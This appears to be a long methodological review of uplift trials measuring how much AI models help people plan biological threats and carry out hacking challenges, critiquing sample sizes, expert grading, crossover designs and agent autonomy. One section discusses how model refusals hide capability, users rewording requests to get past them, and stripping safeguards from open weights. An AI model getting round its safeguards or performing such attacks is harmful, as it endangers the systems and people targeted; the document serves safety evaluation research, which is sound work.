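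Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures when it worked alone, about the same as the biologists who used it. These experts therefore seem to have missed much less of what the model could do than Zhang and colleagues' novices did on some tasks, and to have added little of their own. Both conclusions are tentative because they rest on only five runs and twelve people.

In June, Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could replace specialist knowledge. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, designed a defence against an invented crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outscored every team with one, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

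Six teams are too few to establish that. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance, and the exercise could easily have missed a modest advantage for specialists. Every team used AI, so the exercise doesn't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, although graders could not reliably tell whose work was whose.

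The September card also reports that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors into their plans. Several testers of Mythos Preview thought the model helped most in subjects they knew least about, but one expert tester warned that people may simply be worse at spotting mistakes in those subjects, which could make the uplift seem larger than it is.

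Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of two planning exercises from the Claude Mythos 5.2 card, which came out in November. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants across the two exercises, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed.

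Such statements cannot replace a control group, and neither can the belief of Active Site's internet-only participants that AI would have helped them. The graders' estimates of time saved are also guesses, because nobody did the work.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably did not cross Anthropic's higher risk threshold for biology, but doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. He also asks what score would have counted as crossing it. The Mythos Preview trial did have a numerical benchmark, an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures, which makes its result easier to judge.

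MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision found that Anthropic's judgement depended mostly on the model's failures in sessions with experts and non-experts. Most of these exercises had a dozen people or fewer, and several had no comparison group working without AI.

Other developers' trials can be just as small. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, describes 20 novices who wrote plans, ten with Reflection's new model Beam and ten with a rival model, Kimi K3. The average scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the difference was not significant and one participant's score was far from the rest. In a group of ten, one score of 60 and nine zeros give an average of 6. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The comparison supports the narrower claim that the trial found no sign that Beam adds to what Kimi K3 already offers. It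 can't show whether either model helps more than a search engine, because every participant had AI.

### Expert grades as guesses about execution

In all the trials of written plans, the experts grading a plan are guessing what would happen if somebody carried it out, and they may guess wrong. In Si and colleagues' study of research ideas, expert reviewers expected the AI's ideas to work better than those of human experts, but the advantage disappeared once researchers had tried them.

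Gupta and colleagues accept the point and describe their experts' grades as projective, meaning that the experts are predicting an outcome nobody has observed. They call this unavoidable because researchers must not let anyone carry out an attack plan, and they think the field has to develop better substitutes for execution. Anthropic likewise says it could not test whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work.

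Grading errors can exaggerate the benefit of AI if experts overrate plans written with it by more than plans written without it. Suppose the true quality is 3 out of 10 without AI and 4 with it, and the experts overrate the first group by one point and the second by three. They will then give scores of 4 and 7, so a real gain of one point will look like a gain of three. If they overrate every plan by two points instead, the difference between the groups stays the same.

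Hiding who used AI does not prevent this error, because the writing itself can mislead graders. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers written with AI were longer and contained more step-by-step lists. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes gave precise figures that were guesses. A grader who doesn't recalculate such figures may give credit for them.

Experts can also be too harsh. They may mark a missing detail as fatal when any competent technician would fill it in, or reject an unfamiliar method that would have worked.

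The reply from Gupta and colleagues is right about weapons, but researchers can still test the graders on something harmless. Experts could grade a few hundred plans for a safe laboratory procedure, half of them written with AI. Technicians who don't know the grades would then carry out every plan exactly as written, including those the experts expected to fail. Suppose plans graded 7 out of 10 work 60% of the time when people wrote them without AI, but only 30% when they wrote them with it. The experts would then be overrating the AI-assisted plans, and researchers would know roughly how much to discount similar grades in a study where nobody can check the result. The correction would be less reliable for hazardous plans that differ a lot from the safe procedure.

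## Hacking trials in which the AI advises and a person operates

In hacking trials, researchers can let people carry out a whole attack on computers set up for the purpose, instead of relying on experts' guesses about a plan. Many trials use a capture-the-flag exercise, in which participants prove success by finding a hidden string of text. The work needs no manual skill beyond typing, and a chatbot can take over a little of the execution by writing out commands for a novice to copy. The person still has to run each command, read the result, describe it to the chatbot and decide what to do next.

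### RAND's randomized trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that UK AISI commissioned to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. RAND ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half could use AI models as chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half could not use AI.

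The main tasks were three attack chains of differing difficulty, each a complete operation made up of several questions. Participants had eight hours.

| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in completion from AI, easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of finishers with AI compared with finishers without it | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
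| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI |

The completion gains were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. A trial of this size measures even an 18-point gain imprecisely once the participants are divided by skill. For example, if each arm had 39 novices and AI raised their success rate from 20% to 38%, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 38.

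The evidence that novices gained more than technical people is weaker still, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain gains. If there were also 39 technical people in each arm, and AI raised their success rate from 50% to 55%, the interval for the 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would run from −17 to 43 points. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 415 people in each of the four groups. Aguirre and colleagues call this "limited evidence", but note that other studies have also found that AI narrows skill gaps.

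Percentage points can also make the two gains look more different than they are. If technical people's success rate had risen from 90% to 95%, AI would have halved their failures, while a rise from 20% to 38% removes less than a quarter of the novices' failures.

The speed ratios cover only people who finished, so random assignment does not ensure that the groups being compared are similar. The gains in speed and completion may also reflect the same benefit. A novice who needs 12 hours without AI would run out of time, but one working 2.2 times as fast would finish in about five and a half hours. A trial with a longer time limit might find a smaller gain in completion and the same gain in speed.

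Too few people completed the harder chains to reveal any difference between the arms. Even if nobody in an arm of 78 people had finished, the true success rate could be as high as 3.8%, so AI might have doubled or tripled a very low rate without a detectable difference in the results. The trial is better evidence that people like these, with 2025 chatbots and eight hours, rarely completed a difficult attack. But Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI agents available in April 2026 solved every challenge in under an hour.

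### Help in getting started and help with the rest

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would help people throughout the chain.

The distinction matters for locating the bottleneck, but it is hard to see in the data. In an invented example, people without AI have a 60% chance of getting past each question they reach. One AI raises that chance to 90% for the first question only, and another raises it to 70% for every question.

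| Questions passed | No AI | AI helps only with the first | AI helps equally with all |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| At least 2 | 36% | 54% | 49% |
| At least 3 | 22% | 32% | 34% |
| At least 4 | 13% | 19% | 24% |

The AI that helps only at the start gives people a lead of 30 percentage points after one question and about 6 after four. The AI that helps equally on every question gives them a lead of 10 points after one question and 11 after four, so it raises completion more. RAND's results look more like the first pattern. People can keep the benefit of a good start even as their lead shrinks in percentage points. With the first AI, they remain one and a half times as likely as people without AI to get past each stage. With the second, that ratio grows from about 1.2 to almost 1.9 because the help adds up. Researchers should report the ratio as well as the gap. The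 ratio falls, however, if AI helps weaker people get past the first question.

Early gains could have at least three sources. The AI may have supplied knowledge, such as what a tool does or what a question means. It may have given people confidence that they could do the task. Or it may have made them more persistent, because a stuck novice can always ask the chatbot for something else to try. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends collecting data on mechanisms like these, and a few changes to the trial would help tell them apart.

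| Change to the trial | If the gain comes from knowledge | If it comes from confidence or persistence |
|---|---|---|
| The group without AI gets a short beginner's guide | The gap shrinks | The gap stays |
| A third group gets a chatbot that encourages people but gives no technical help | This group does no better than the group without AI | This group does better |
| Everyone has to work on each question for a fixed time | The gap stays | The gap shrinks |

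These tests are imperfect because a beginner's guide may also raise confidence, and people can sit through a fixed time without trying. To separate confidence from persistence, researchers could ask people before each question how likely they are to solve it, and use computer logs to measure how long they actively work. If AI users feel more confident but don't work longer than the others, persistence isn't the explanation.

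Another useful test would be to take the AI away from a randomly chosen half of its users after the first questions. If they do as well on the remaining questions as the people who keep it, the AI mainly helped them start. If they do worse, it was also helping with the later steps, even if the overall figures didn't show it.

Participants always know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect how hard they try. Those without it may give up sooner because they feel at a disadvantage. Paskov and colleagues say such effects can be treated either as a distortion or as part of how people really use AI. A forecast of real attacks should include the effect of motivation, because an attacker who keeps going is more dangerous whatever the reason. RAND advises companies' security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers. Researchers looking for the bottleneck have to remove the effect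 of motivation, or they will credit the AI with knowledge it did not supply.

### How refusals hide what a model can do

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once. Of those, 40% (about 16 people, or a fifth of the AI group) needed three or more follow-up messages. Either a refusal or a wrong answer can leave a participant stuck, so if a trial records only success or failure, readers can mistake a safeguard for a missing capability.

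Suppose AI would raise success from 20% to 60% if it answered everything, but half of its users get refusals and gain nothing from it. The success rate in the AI arm is then 40%, and the measured uplift is 20 points instead of 40. The loss in RAND's trial was probably smaller, since many people needed only one or two follow-ups, though each follow-up used some of the eight hours.

Refusals could also produce the onboarding pattern. A question about what a tool does looks harmless, but a request for help late in an operation looks more like an attack. If models refused the later requests more often, AI would seem to help only at the start, even if the models were equally capable at every step. Counting refusals for each question would test this.

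Whether refusals count as a distortion depends on what the trial is for. A company that wants to know what ordinary users can do with its released product should leave refusals in. It needs an estimate without refusals if it wants to know what would happen if users got around the safeguards, or if it plans to publish the model's weights, since users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

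A fair test of how much a model's safeguards reduce success would randomly assign some participants to a version of the same model with its safeguards off. The difference in success between the two AI arms would measure the safeguards' effect, and the arm without safeguards would show what the model can contribute. Comparing people who met refusals with people who didn't would not measure this effect. People who get further into an attack chain make more requests that a model might refuse, so those who met refusals may be the more successful ones.

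If a developer won't provide such a version, researchers can still label every request in the logs as answered, refused or answered after rewording, and record the time lost to refusals. They should also record the date of each request, because a model can start refusing more often after an unannounced update and trials can run for months. RAND's lasted about five.

Tests of AI alone have the same problem. The *Cyber Weapon Index* from the consulting firm Booz Allen, which ranks models by hacking ability, marks the models that refused to carry out attacks without special authorization and notes that they may still be able to find software flaws.

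### A study of reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its original source code. Security analysts use it to study malicious software, and attackers use it to look for flaws. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues tested how much AI helps with reverse engineering. Their 48 participants, 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts, each worked on two programs, one with AI and one without. The order of the programs and which one came with AI were both randomized.

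Participants could read the code but not run it. The AI could summarize a section of code, suggest names for its parts, recognize standard algorithms, look up documentation or search for vulnerabilities. Participants could also chat with it freely. The default model was GPT-4o, so the study provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. When participants felt they had finished, they wrote an explanation of how to solve the challenge, and two graders scored it from 0 to 8. The graders agreed on 98% of the individual points.

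The main measure was points per minute. Novices scored about 0.04 without AI and 0.07 with it, a 98% increase based on the unrounded scores. Experts showed no significant change. Novices with AI did not differ significantly from experts, but groups of 24 are too small to establish that the two were equal. The novices' gain had a p-value of 0.03, which does not meet the 0.005 threshold that the 2026 guidelines recommend for new claims.

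Points per minute is also an odd measure of success. Someone who earns 2 points in 10 minutes and stops scores 0.20, while someone who earns all 8 points in 80 minutes scores 0.10. Participants chose when to stop, so AI could raise the rate by helping people reach a partial answer quickly, without helping more of them solve the challenge. The study is good evidence that AI sped up novices' understanding, but weaker evidence that it would help them complete an attack.

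### Which kinds of help worked

The AI was most useful for standard code. It correctly named 85% of the functions (self-contained sections of a program) that used well-known algorithms, compared with 66% for people. On other functions, the AI was right 57% of the time and people 65%. Experts with AI finished some of the standard functions more than twice as fast, but spent much longer on two with custom logic. They may have spent the time they saved on the harder parts, or the AI may have confused them there.

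Short AI summaries seemed to help when people used them to rename functions themselves, since participants who often did this understood more per minute. AI also increased the number of names, comments and other labels that people added to the code, from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. However, understanding was significantly linked only with the labels that people wrote themselves, not with those the AI wrote. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes a person commit to an idea of what the code does.

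The feature for finding vulnerabilities had the worst results. People who used it more tended to score lower, and three participants reported a nonexistent flaw that the AI had suggested, after spending more than three times the average time on the functions involved. But false leads from AI were not the main source of error overall. According to a summary from EURECOM, one of the three institutions behind the study, AI suggestions caused false ideas in about 20% of sessions. But the paper itself reports misunderstandings in 20 of the 96 written answers, and ten of those came from sessions without AI.

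The timing of help seemed to matter more than the amount. The ten best and ten worst performers asked for help about equally often, but the worst asked twice as many questions about each function. People who asked all their questions about a function when they first looked at it averaged 0.13 points per minute, compared with 0.08 for all AI users. This resembles RAND's finding that AI helps people get started, except that here the start is the first look at each function.

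These patterns don't show that asking early works better, because people chose how to use the AI, as in Active Site's trial, and those who were lost may have kept asking. A trial could test this by giving some people AI help only on their first visit to each function and others only on later visits.

Participants' opinions are a poor guide to how much AI helped them. Of the 48 participants, 44 agreed that AI had helped them understand functions faster. Most of the experts agreed, even though their overall rate hardly changed.

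### Separate groups or each person as their own control

RAND compared different people with and without AI, while Basque and colleagues used a crossover design. The main advantage of a crossover is that a skilled person is skilled in both sessions, so differences in skill largely cancel out. If the scores vary by the same amount in both conditions, the saving is:

people needed in a crossover = people needed in separate groups × (1 − r) ÷ 2

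Here r is the correlation between people's scores in the two sessions. With r = 0.6, a crossover with 48 people is as precise as a trial with 240 people in separate groups. Even with no correlation, a crossover needs half as many people, because each person supplies two results.

Researchers get the full benefit of testing each person twice only if they compare that person's two scores. Basque and colleagues instead analysed the sessions with and without AI as if they came from different people. With a correlation of r = 0.6 between the two scores, a paired analysis would have made the margin of error 37% smaller. Their method was therefore probably too cautious. It may have missed a modest gain for experts, but this doesn't undermine the gain they found for novices.

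The drawback of a crossover is that the first session can affect the second, because people may improve with practice or get tired. Suppose a novice scores 3 points without AI, AI adds 2, and practice adds 1 to the second session's score.

| Order | Score with AI | Score without AI | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| AI second | 6 | 3 | 3 |

If half the participants use AI first and half use it second, the average gain is 2 points, which is correct. If everyone used AI second, as in Amazon's test of revising plans, the measured gain would be 3 points.

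Randomizing the order doesn't prevent carryover effects, in which something people learn in one session changes their score in the next. Suppose the people who had AI first also learned something from it that adds another point to their session without AI. They now score 5 in both sessions, so their apparent gain is zero and the average gain falls to 1.5. Carryover is most likely when AI teaches people the basics. If RAND is right that AI mainly gets novices started, a crossover would tend to understate its benefit, because people would keep that head start in the session without AI.

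Basque and colleagues argue that their two programs were different enough to prevent carryover. That difference addresses knowledge of a particular program, but people might still carry over general habits learned from the AI or familiarity with the software. A simple check is to compare only the first sessions, before any carryover can happen. In the example, this gives 5 against 3, the correct gain of 2 points, but it leaves only about 12 novices in each group, too few for a precise answer.

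A crossover also needs two equally difficult tasks, because nobody can come fresh to the same challenge twice. Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between their programs when people worked without AI, and 31 of the 48 participants agreed that the two were similarly difficult. Yet across all sessions, both experts and novices averaged more than a point higher on one program than on the other. If 15 of the 24 novices happened to get AI on the easier program and nine on the harder one, that imbalance alone would add about a third of a point to the apparent gain from AI. Researchers can prevent this by having exactly half of each group use AI on one program and half on the other, with exactly half of the people in each half using AI first.

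Crossover trials, in which each person works both with and without AI, suit short tasks that come in many similar versions, such as understanding a piece of code. For long attack chains, separate groups work better because people learn a lot along the way and a second chain of equal difficulty is hard to build. A trial could also combine the two designs by keeping people in separate groups for the full chain, then giving everyone a set of short tasks with AI access randomly assigned for each task. Researchers could use the short tasks to learn which kinds of advice help, and the full chain to learn whether that help is enough for people to finish.

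## Hacking trials in which the AI operates and a person directs

In June 2026, RAND reported that AI agents had solved every challenge from its 157-person hacking trial, including the attack chains that almost no participants with a chatbot had finished. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer, with the 4.6 versions of Sonnet and Opus. Each challenge took less than an hour, and running the models on the whole set cost under $20. The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and otherwise did little more than deal with frozen processes.

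### What RAND's retest locates

In the retest, an AI did the operating instead of a person. It also took over the planning, because the prompts contained no plan. The retest is therefore close to an AI-alone arm, and it can't show how well an agent would carry out a novice's plan.

The agents also ran on newer models, from 2026, while participants in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues had used chatbots from 2025. Separating the effect of the role from the effect of the model would require testing four combinations of role and model, and the two studies cover only two of them.

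| | AI advises, person operates | AI operates |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Almost nobody finished the harder chains in eight hours | Missing |
| 2026 models | Missing | Agents solved every challenge in under an hour each |

Suppose 2% of people finish a hard chain with a 2025 chatbot, and a 2026 agent finishes it 95% of the time. The next table uses invented success rates to show what we could learn from the missing cells.

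| 2025 models as agents | 2026 models as chatbots | What was needed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | Letting the AI operate |
| 5% | 85% | Better models |
| 5% | 5% | Both changes together |
| 85% | 85% | Either change alone |

Testing 2025 models as agents costs less than testing 2026 models as chatbots because it needs no participants. But companies eventually withdraw old models, so researchers who run a human trial should test the same models as agents while they still can. Testing 2026 models as chatbots means recruiting new people, but a few dozen per arm would be enough to detect a large effect, such as a rise from 2% to 30%.

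*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) reports agent scores on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5 solved 46% to 49% of them, depending on the software around it, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 38%. RAND's participants had used both models as chatbots. Cybench's tasks differ from RAND's, so these scores can't fill the missing cell, but they suggest that 2025 agents would have solved some of RAND's challenges and failed others.

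Better models probably explain part of the change too. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes private challenges that newer models can solve but earlier ones could not, with an AI operating throughout. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have about tripled between August 2025 and April 2026.

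Results also depend on the software that turns a model into an agent. Lin and colleagues tested agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines and scored them on the number, difficulty and seriousness of the flaws they found. With all three agents running GPT-5, their system ARTEMIS scored 53, OpenAI's Codex 39 and a simpler agent 19. ARTEMIS keeps notes and splits long jobs into sessions, while the other two stopped within two hours. On the short Cybench tasks, ARTEMIS did hardly better than the simpler agent with the same model. This would be expected if the work on the large network was horizon-gated, because the extra software helps an agent keep going but adds no hacking knowledge.

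Refusals could also distort the results in the missing cell. Claude Code refused to take part in Lin and colleagues' test, although ARTEMIS used the same model without a refusal.

Two features of RAND's retest limit how far its result generalizes. One model built on progress another model had made, so not every run was independent, and its time and cost were lower than they would have been from a fresh start. The target systems also had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders who can detect an attack and respond.

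### Using graded help to find what an agent lacks

When an agent fails a task, researchers can have a person give it gradually more help until it succeeds. The smallest amount of help that works indicates what the agent was missing.

| Help | What the person supplies | What success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Another attempt | Nothing | The agent was unlucky the first time |
| A choice among steps the AI proposes | Judgment | The agent had the right idea but didn't pick it |
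| The next subtask | Planning | The agent can do the steps but loses its way |
| A hint | Knowledge | The agent lacked a fact or failed to look for it |
| Full instructions | Knowledge and planning | The agent can execute, since nothing else was left to it |

An expert can help an agent substantially just by choosing among its proposed steps, without writing any commands. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent's first idea at each step is right 60% of the time. Working alone, with no chance to correct mistakes, the agent finishes the task 0.6% of the time. If it proposes five independent ideas at each step and the expert always recognises a right one, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task about 90%. In practice, an agent's five ideas tend to resemble one another, so the gain would be smaller. Researchers can measure the expert's contribution by counting how often the expert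 rejects the agent's first idea, and by comparing the success rate with the rate when ideas are chosen at random.

A harmless office task shows how the method works. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in the position of a new intern who has to find out how a company does things. On hard tasks, hints from a person raised the older model GPT-4o's average score, the share of checkpoints passed, from 0.24 to 0.83.

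In one task, the agent had to plan an advertising campaign. It scored 0.31 alone, 0.62 with the correct data, 0.85 when told which kind of calculation to use, and 1.00 with both hints. It therefore lacked both the data and the method, and could do the rest itself. Partial credit can mislead, because the agent scored 0.85 for using the right method on the wrong data, even though its final answer was wrong.

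In the other task, the agent had to plan a staff event. Telling it the valid dates and giving it the files raised its score from 0.17 to 0.72. Neither more guidance on the data nor a complete strategy changed the score further. The agent still got the final calculations wrong, so the remaining obstacle was execution. When further help stops raising the score, the problem probably lies in a role that the help doesn't cover.

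A better model can sometimes make the hints unnecessary. On the benchmark's full set of hard tasks, with no human help, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.56 and GPT-4o scored 0.19. A bottleneck found through graded help is therefore specific to the model tested and may disappear with the next one.

### Graded help in hacking tests

Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) ran an early hacking trial of this kind in *AUTOPENBENCH*. They built 33 vulnerable systems, 22 for basic exercises and 11 with publicly known flaws. They tested GPT-4o both as an agent working alone and as an agent that received one subtask at a time from a person and reported back after each.

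| | Agent alone | Agent with subtasks from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Basic exercises | 6 of 22 | 13 of 22 |
| Publicly known flaws | 1 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Total | 7 of 33 (21%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |

The intermediate results partly support the conclusion that the agent could execute but couldn't plan. On the systems with known flaws, the agent working alone found the flaw about half the time, while the assisted agent found it every time and exploited it in nine of 11 cases.

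But the person checked the agent's work as well as planning it. In one sample instruction, they tell the agent that it has made a mistake and should correct it. The software also cleared the agent's working memory after each subtask, and Gioacchini and colleagues think this helped by removing irrelevant text. The rise from 21% to 64% therefore combines the effects of planning, checking and clearing the memory. Using a fixed list of subtasks written before the run would remove the corrections. Testing an agent that wrote its own subtasks and cleared its memory after each one would show how much the clearing helped.

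Subtasks also helped much less in some areas than in others. With them, the agent went from solving one of five exercises on access to accounts and files to solving four, but in cryptography it went from none of four to only one. On several tasks, the agent kept repeating an approach that couldn't work, with or without subtasks, because it lacked the necessary knowledge or executed poorly.

More recently, Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS graded hints about four flaws that it had missed on the university network but human professionals had found. The agent searched for each flaw at five levels of help, with one run of up to two hours per level. It found three of the four with the most detailed hint, two each with the medium and low hints, none with general information, and one at the lowest level, where the hint named only the machine to examine.

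Because the agent found each flaw at least once, Lin and colleagues conclude that it had trouble recognising flaws, not exploiting them. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The agent succeeded in eight of the 20 runs. If the hints had made no difference and every run had a 40% chance of success, five attempts at each flaw would still have given the agent a 72% chance of finding all four at least once. According to the table of results, the agent found one flaw with the least help but not with the most, though the paper's text gives different levels for that flaw. Five runs at each level would show whether the hints mattered.

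The agent may instead have stopped searching too soon, which is a planning problem. When it missed its target, it had often reported minor flaws on the same machine and moved on. Researchers could test this by telling the agent only that the machine has a more serious flaw than the ones it has reported. If the agent then finds that flaw, it was able to recognise it and had given up too early.

### Competitions with different levels of autonomy

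Hacking competitions give people and agents the same new challenges at the same time. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at IBM and the American university William & Mary, describes a 24-hour event that comes closest to providing RAND's missing comparison. The researchers gave 41 of the 95 participants a chat assistant with three Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. They also ran the same three models as agents in four software packages, making 12 combinations.

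The best agent solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost roughly $95. Since many of the human teams had access to the same models, this result suggests that letting a 2025 model operate could make a large difference without any improvement in the model.

However, the 4,900 points are the best result from 12 combinations of model and package. The median combination solved three or four challenges. With Sonnet 4.5, the four packages solved 12, 11, seven and three challenges, so having the AI operate instead of a person helps only if the agent has good tools. With the best package, switching to the weaker Haiku 3.5 cut the score from 4,900 points to 1,100. The agents also had up to three attempts at each challenge, and people were not randomly assigned to compete with or without the assistant.

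People with the same models did worse, possibly because of how they used the assistant. In the chat logs, participants often pasted in a whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. After the assistant suggested a command, the typical participant ran it and sent back the result within 23 seconds, and participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. Many were in effect slowly relaying commands and results between the AI and the computer. Tang and colleagues blame poor prompts and missing context more than the models' reasoning. An agent that reads the computer's output directly avoids some of these problems.

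The 2025 Cyber Security Awareness Week contest compared levels of autonomy more explicitly. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, report on a ten-day track with 16 challenges. Teams could work with an AI and run the tools themselves, leave everything to an agent, or combine the two.

| Way of working | Teams | Average solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person operates with AI help | 17 | 2.7 | 1 to 8 |
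| Agent alone | 2 | 5.5 | 5 to 6 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 5 to 9 |

Teams chose how to work, and Xi and colleagues warn that the more autonomous teams probably had more experience and engineering skill, so the differences in ranking aren't the effect of autonomy alone. The contest also offered bonus credit for autonomous systems, which may have attracted the strongest teams to them.

The table also leaves out 16 of the 38 teams that took part because they had no valid solution. If all 16 had tried to use an agent alone, that group's average would be 0.6 instead of 5.5, and the group would rank last. This assumption is extreme, but agents are hard to build, and a team whose agent never worked would be missing from the table.

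The organisers did well at keeping people from doing the agent's work. In the agent category, people could set up, start, stop and watch a run, but could not change prompts or enter commands while it was under way. Teams had to submit complete logs, and the judges rejected runs in which someone had given the agent a hint or the final answer did not follow from the recorded work. Trials of agents could adopt the same rules.

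"Human in the loop" can also be a misleading name. Xi and colleagues used an AI to classify 48 conversations from teams that operated the tools themselves. In 29, the team's AI led the problem-solving, and in only one was a person clearly in charge of the plan. Human reviewers agreed with the classifier's labels in 12 of the 15 conversations they checked. Researchers who want to measure human planning therefore can't assume that people plan whenever they have the chance.

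### When direction helped and when it got in the way

The William & Mary event is the clearest case of human direction helping. The developers of the winning agent returned to the five challenges it had failed and let a person intervene. The agent then solved two of them, which raised its score to 5,700 points, ahead of every human team.

In one of those challenges, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, which its computer didn't have. A person told it to examine the program without running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to look at more of the code. The two instructions were direction, but supplying the file fixed a problem with the agent's environment that planning could not have solved.

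The developers also returned only to tasks the AI had failed, so it might have solved one of them on another unaided attempt. A fair test would randomly choose some stalled runs for human help and give the rest the same extra time and money without it.

The contest results by type of challenge give a hint of where direction matters. The figures are average solve rates from Xi and colleagues.

| Type of challenge | Person operates | Agent alone | Hybrid |
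|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 38% | 63% | 60% |
| Websites | 29% | 50% | 33% |
| Reverse engineering | 12% | 0% | 44% |
| Exploiting flaws in programs | 5% | 20% | 27% |

Hybrid teams did best at reverse engineering, where Xi and colleagues think people helped agents make sense of unfamiliar programs. Agents did better without people when hacking websites. The reverse-engineering result rests on only four successes, all by the three hybrid teams and none by the two agent teams. If hybrid and agent teams were equally good, all four successes would still come from hybrid teams about 9% of the time, and more often if one strong team solved several. Tang and colleagues also found that people had an advantage in reverse engineering, which makes the pattern somewhat more believable.

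Direction may matter most once an agent stops making progress. Anthropic reports that in a June 2025 contest, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and stood in fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th out of about 180 teams. How good the agent looked against other teams therefore depended on how long the comparison ran. RAND's newer agents finished before they could stall in this way, so its retest can't show whether they would stall on harder problems.

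A person can also recognise a promising place to look. SC Media reports that an AI agent took about 500 actions over an hour without finding a flaw that a human analyst found in about five minutes. The researchers concluded that agents do well with enough direction and a clear target. One case can't show how often this happens, and Lin and colleagues also saw an agent succeed where people failed. On one old machine, people gave up because their browsers wouldn't open a page, while the agent got in without a browser.

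Whether a director helps overall depends on how often the agent succeeds alone. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time alone. A director turns half of its failures into successes, which adds 20 percentage points, but wrongly redirects a tenth of the runs that would have succeeded, which subtracts 6. Success rises to 74%. If the same director works with an agent that succeeds 90% of the time alone, the director adds 5 points and subtracts 9, so success falls to 86%. Results from 2024 and 2025, when agents failed often, therefore probably overstate how much the same directors would add to the agents of late 2026.

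### Hack The Box's comparison of 1,078 teams

The largest data set comes from Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers a three-day competition in November 2025 with 36 challenges. It compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 teams without AI, counting only teams that attempted a challenge. Of the AI teams, 87 solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the others.

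The company describes no random assignment in what it calls a controlled comparison, so the AI teams may have been more skilled or committed to begin with. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, and some may hardly have tried.

The size of the advantage also depends on how it is calculated. Hack The Box reports that AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times as high as human teams. It divided the AI teams' rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge, then averaged the ratios. Hard challenges can dominate this average. If AI teams solve one challenge 60% of the time and human teams 50%, and the rates on another are 5% and 1%, the ratios are 1.2 and 5, which average 3.1. The AI teams' overall solve rate in this example is 1.3 times as high. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, Hack The Box reports solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7.

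The claim that AI's advantage grows from the easiest challenges to the medium ones has a similar problem. The solve rates were 42.6% and 19.1% on the very easy challenges, and 20.1% and 5.9% on the easy ones. Dividing these averages gives a ratio that rises from 2.2 to 3.4, but the gap falls from 23.5 percentage points to 14.2. The company's advice to give AI to mid-career staff first depends on ratios like these.

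The advantage shrank to 1.69 among the top 5% of teams. This could be because AI helps weaker people more, as the company suggests, or because the top 5% contains few casual entrants, which makes the groups more alike. The ratio also has less room to grow when the human teams already solve most challenges. The best of the 958 human teams solved all 36 challenges, and the best of the 120 AI teams solved 32. One would expect the larger group to have a stronger winner even if both groups were equally good on average.

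Even a fair comparison of these teams would not identify the bottleneck, because the AI teams combined human oversight with agents in different ways and the results don't separate out what the people contributed. The data do show that some teams with 2025 agents could solve most of a professional set of challenges, and that there were three challenges no AI team solved.

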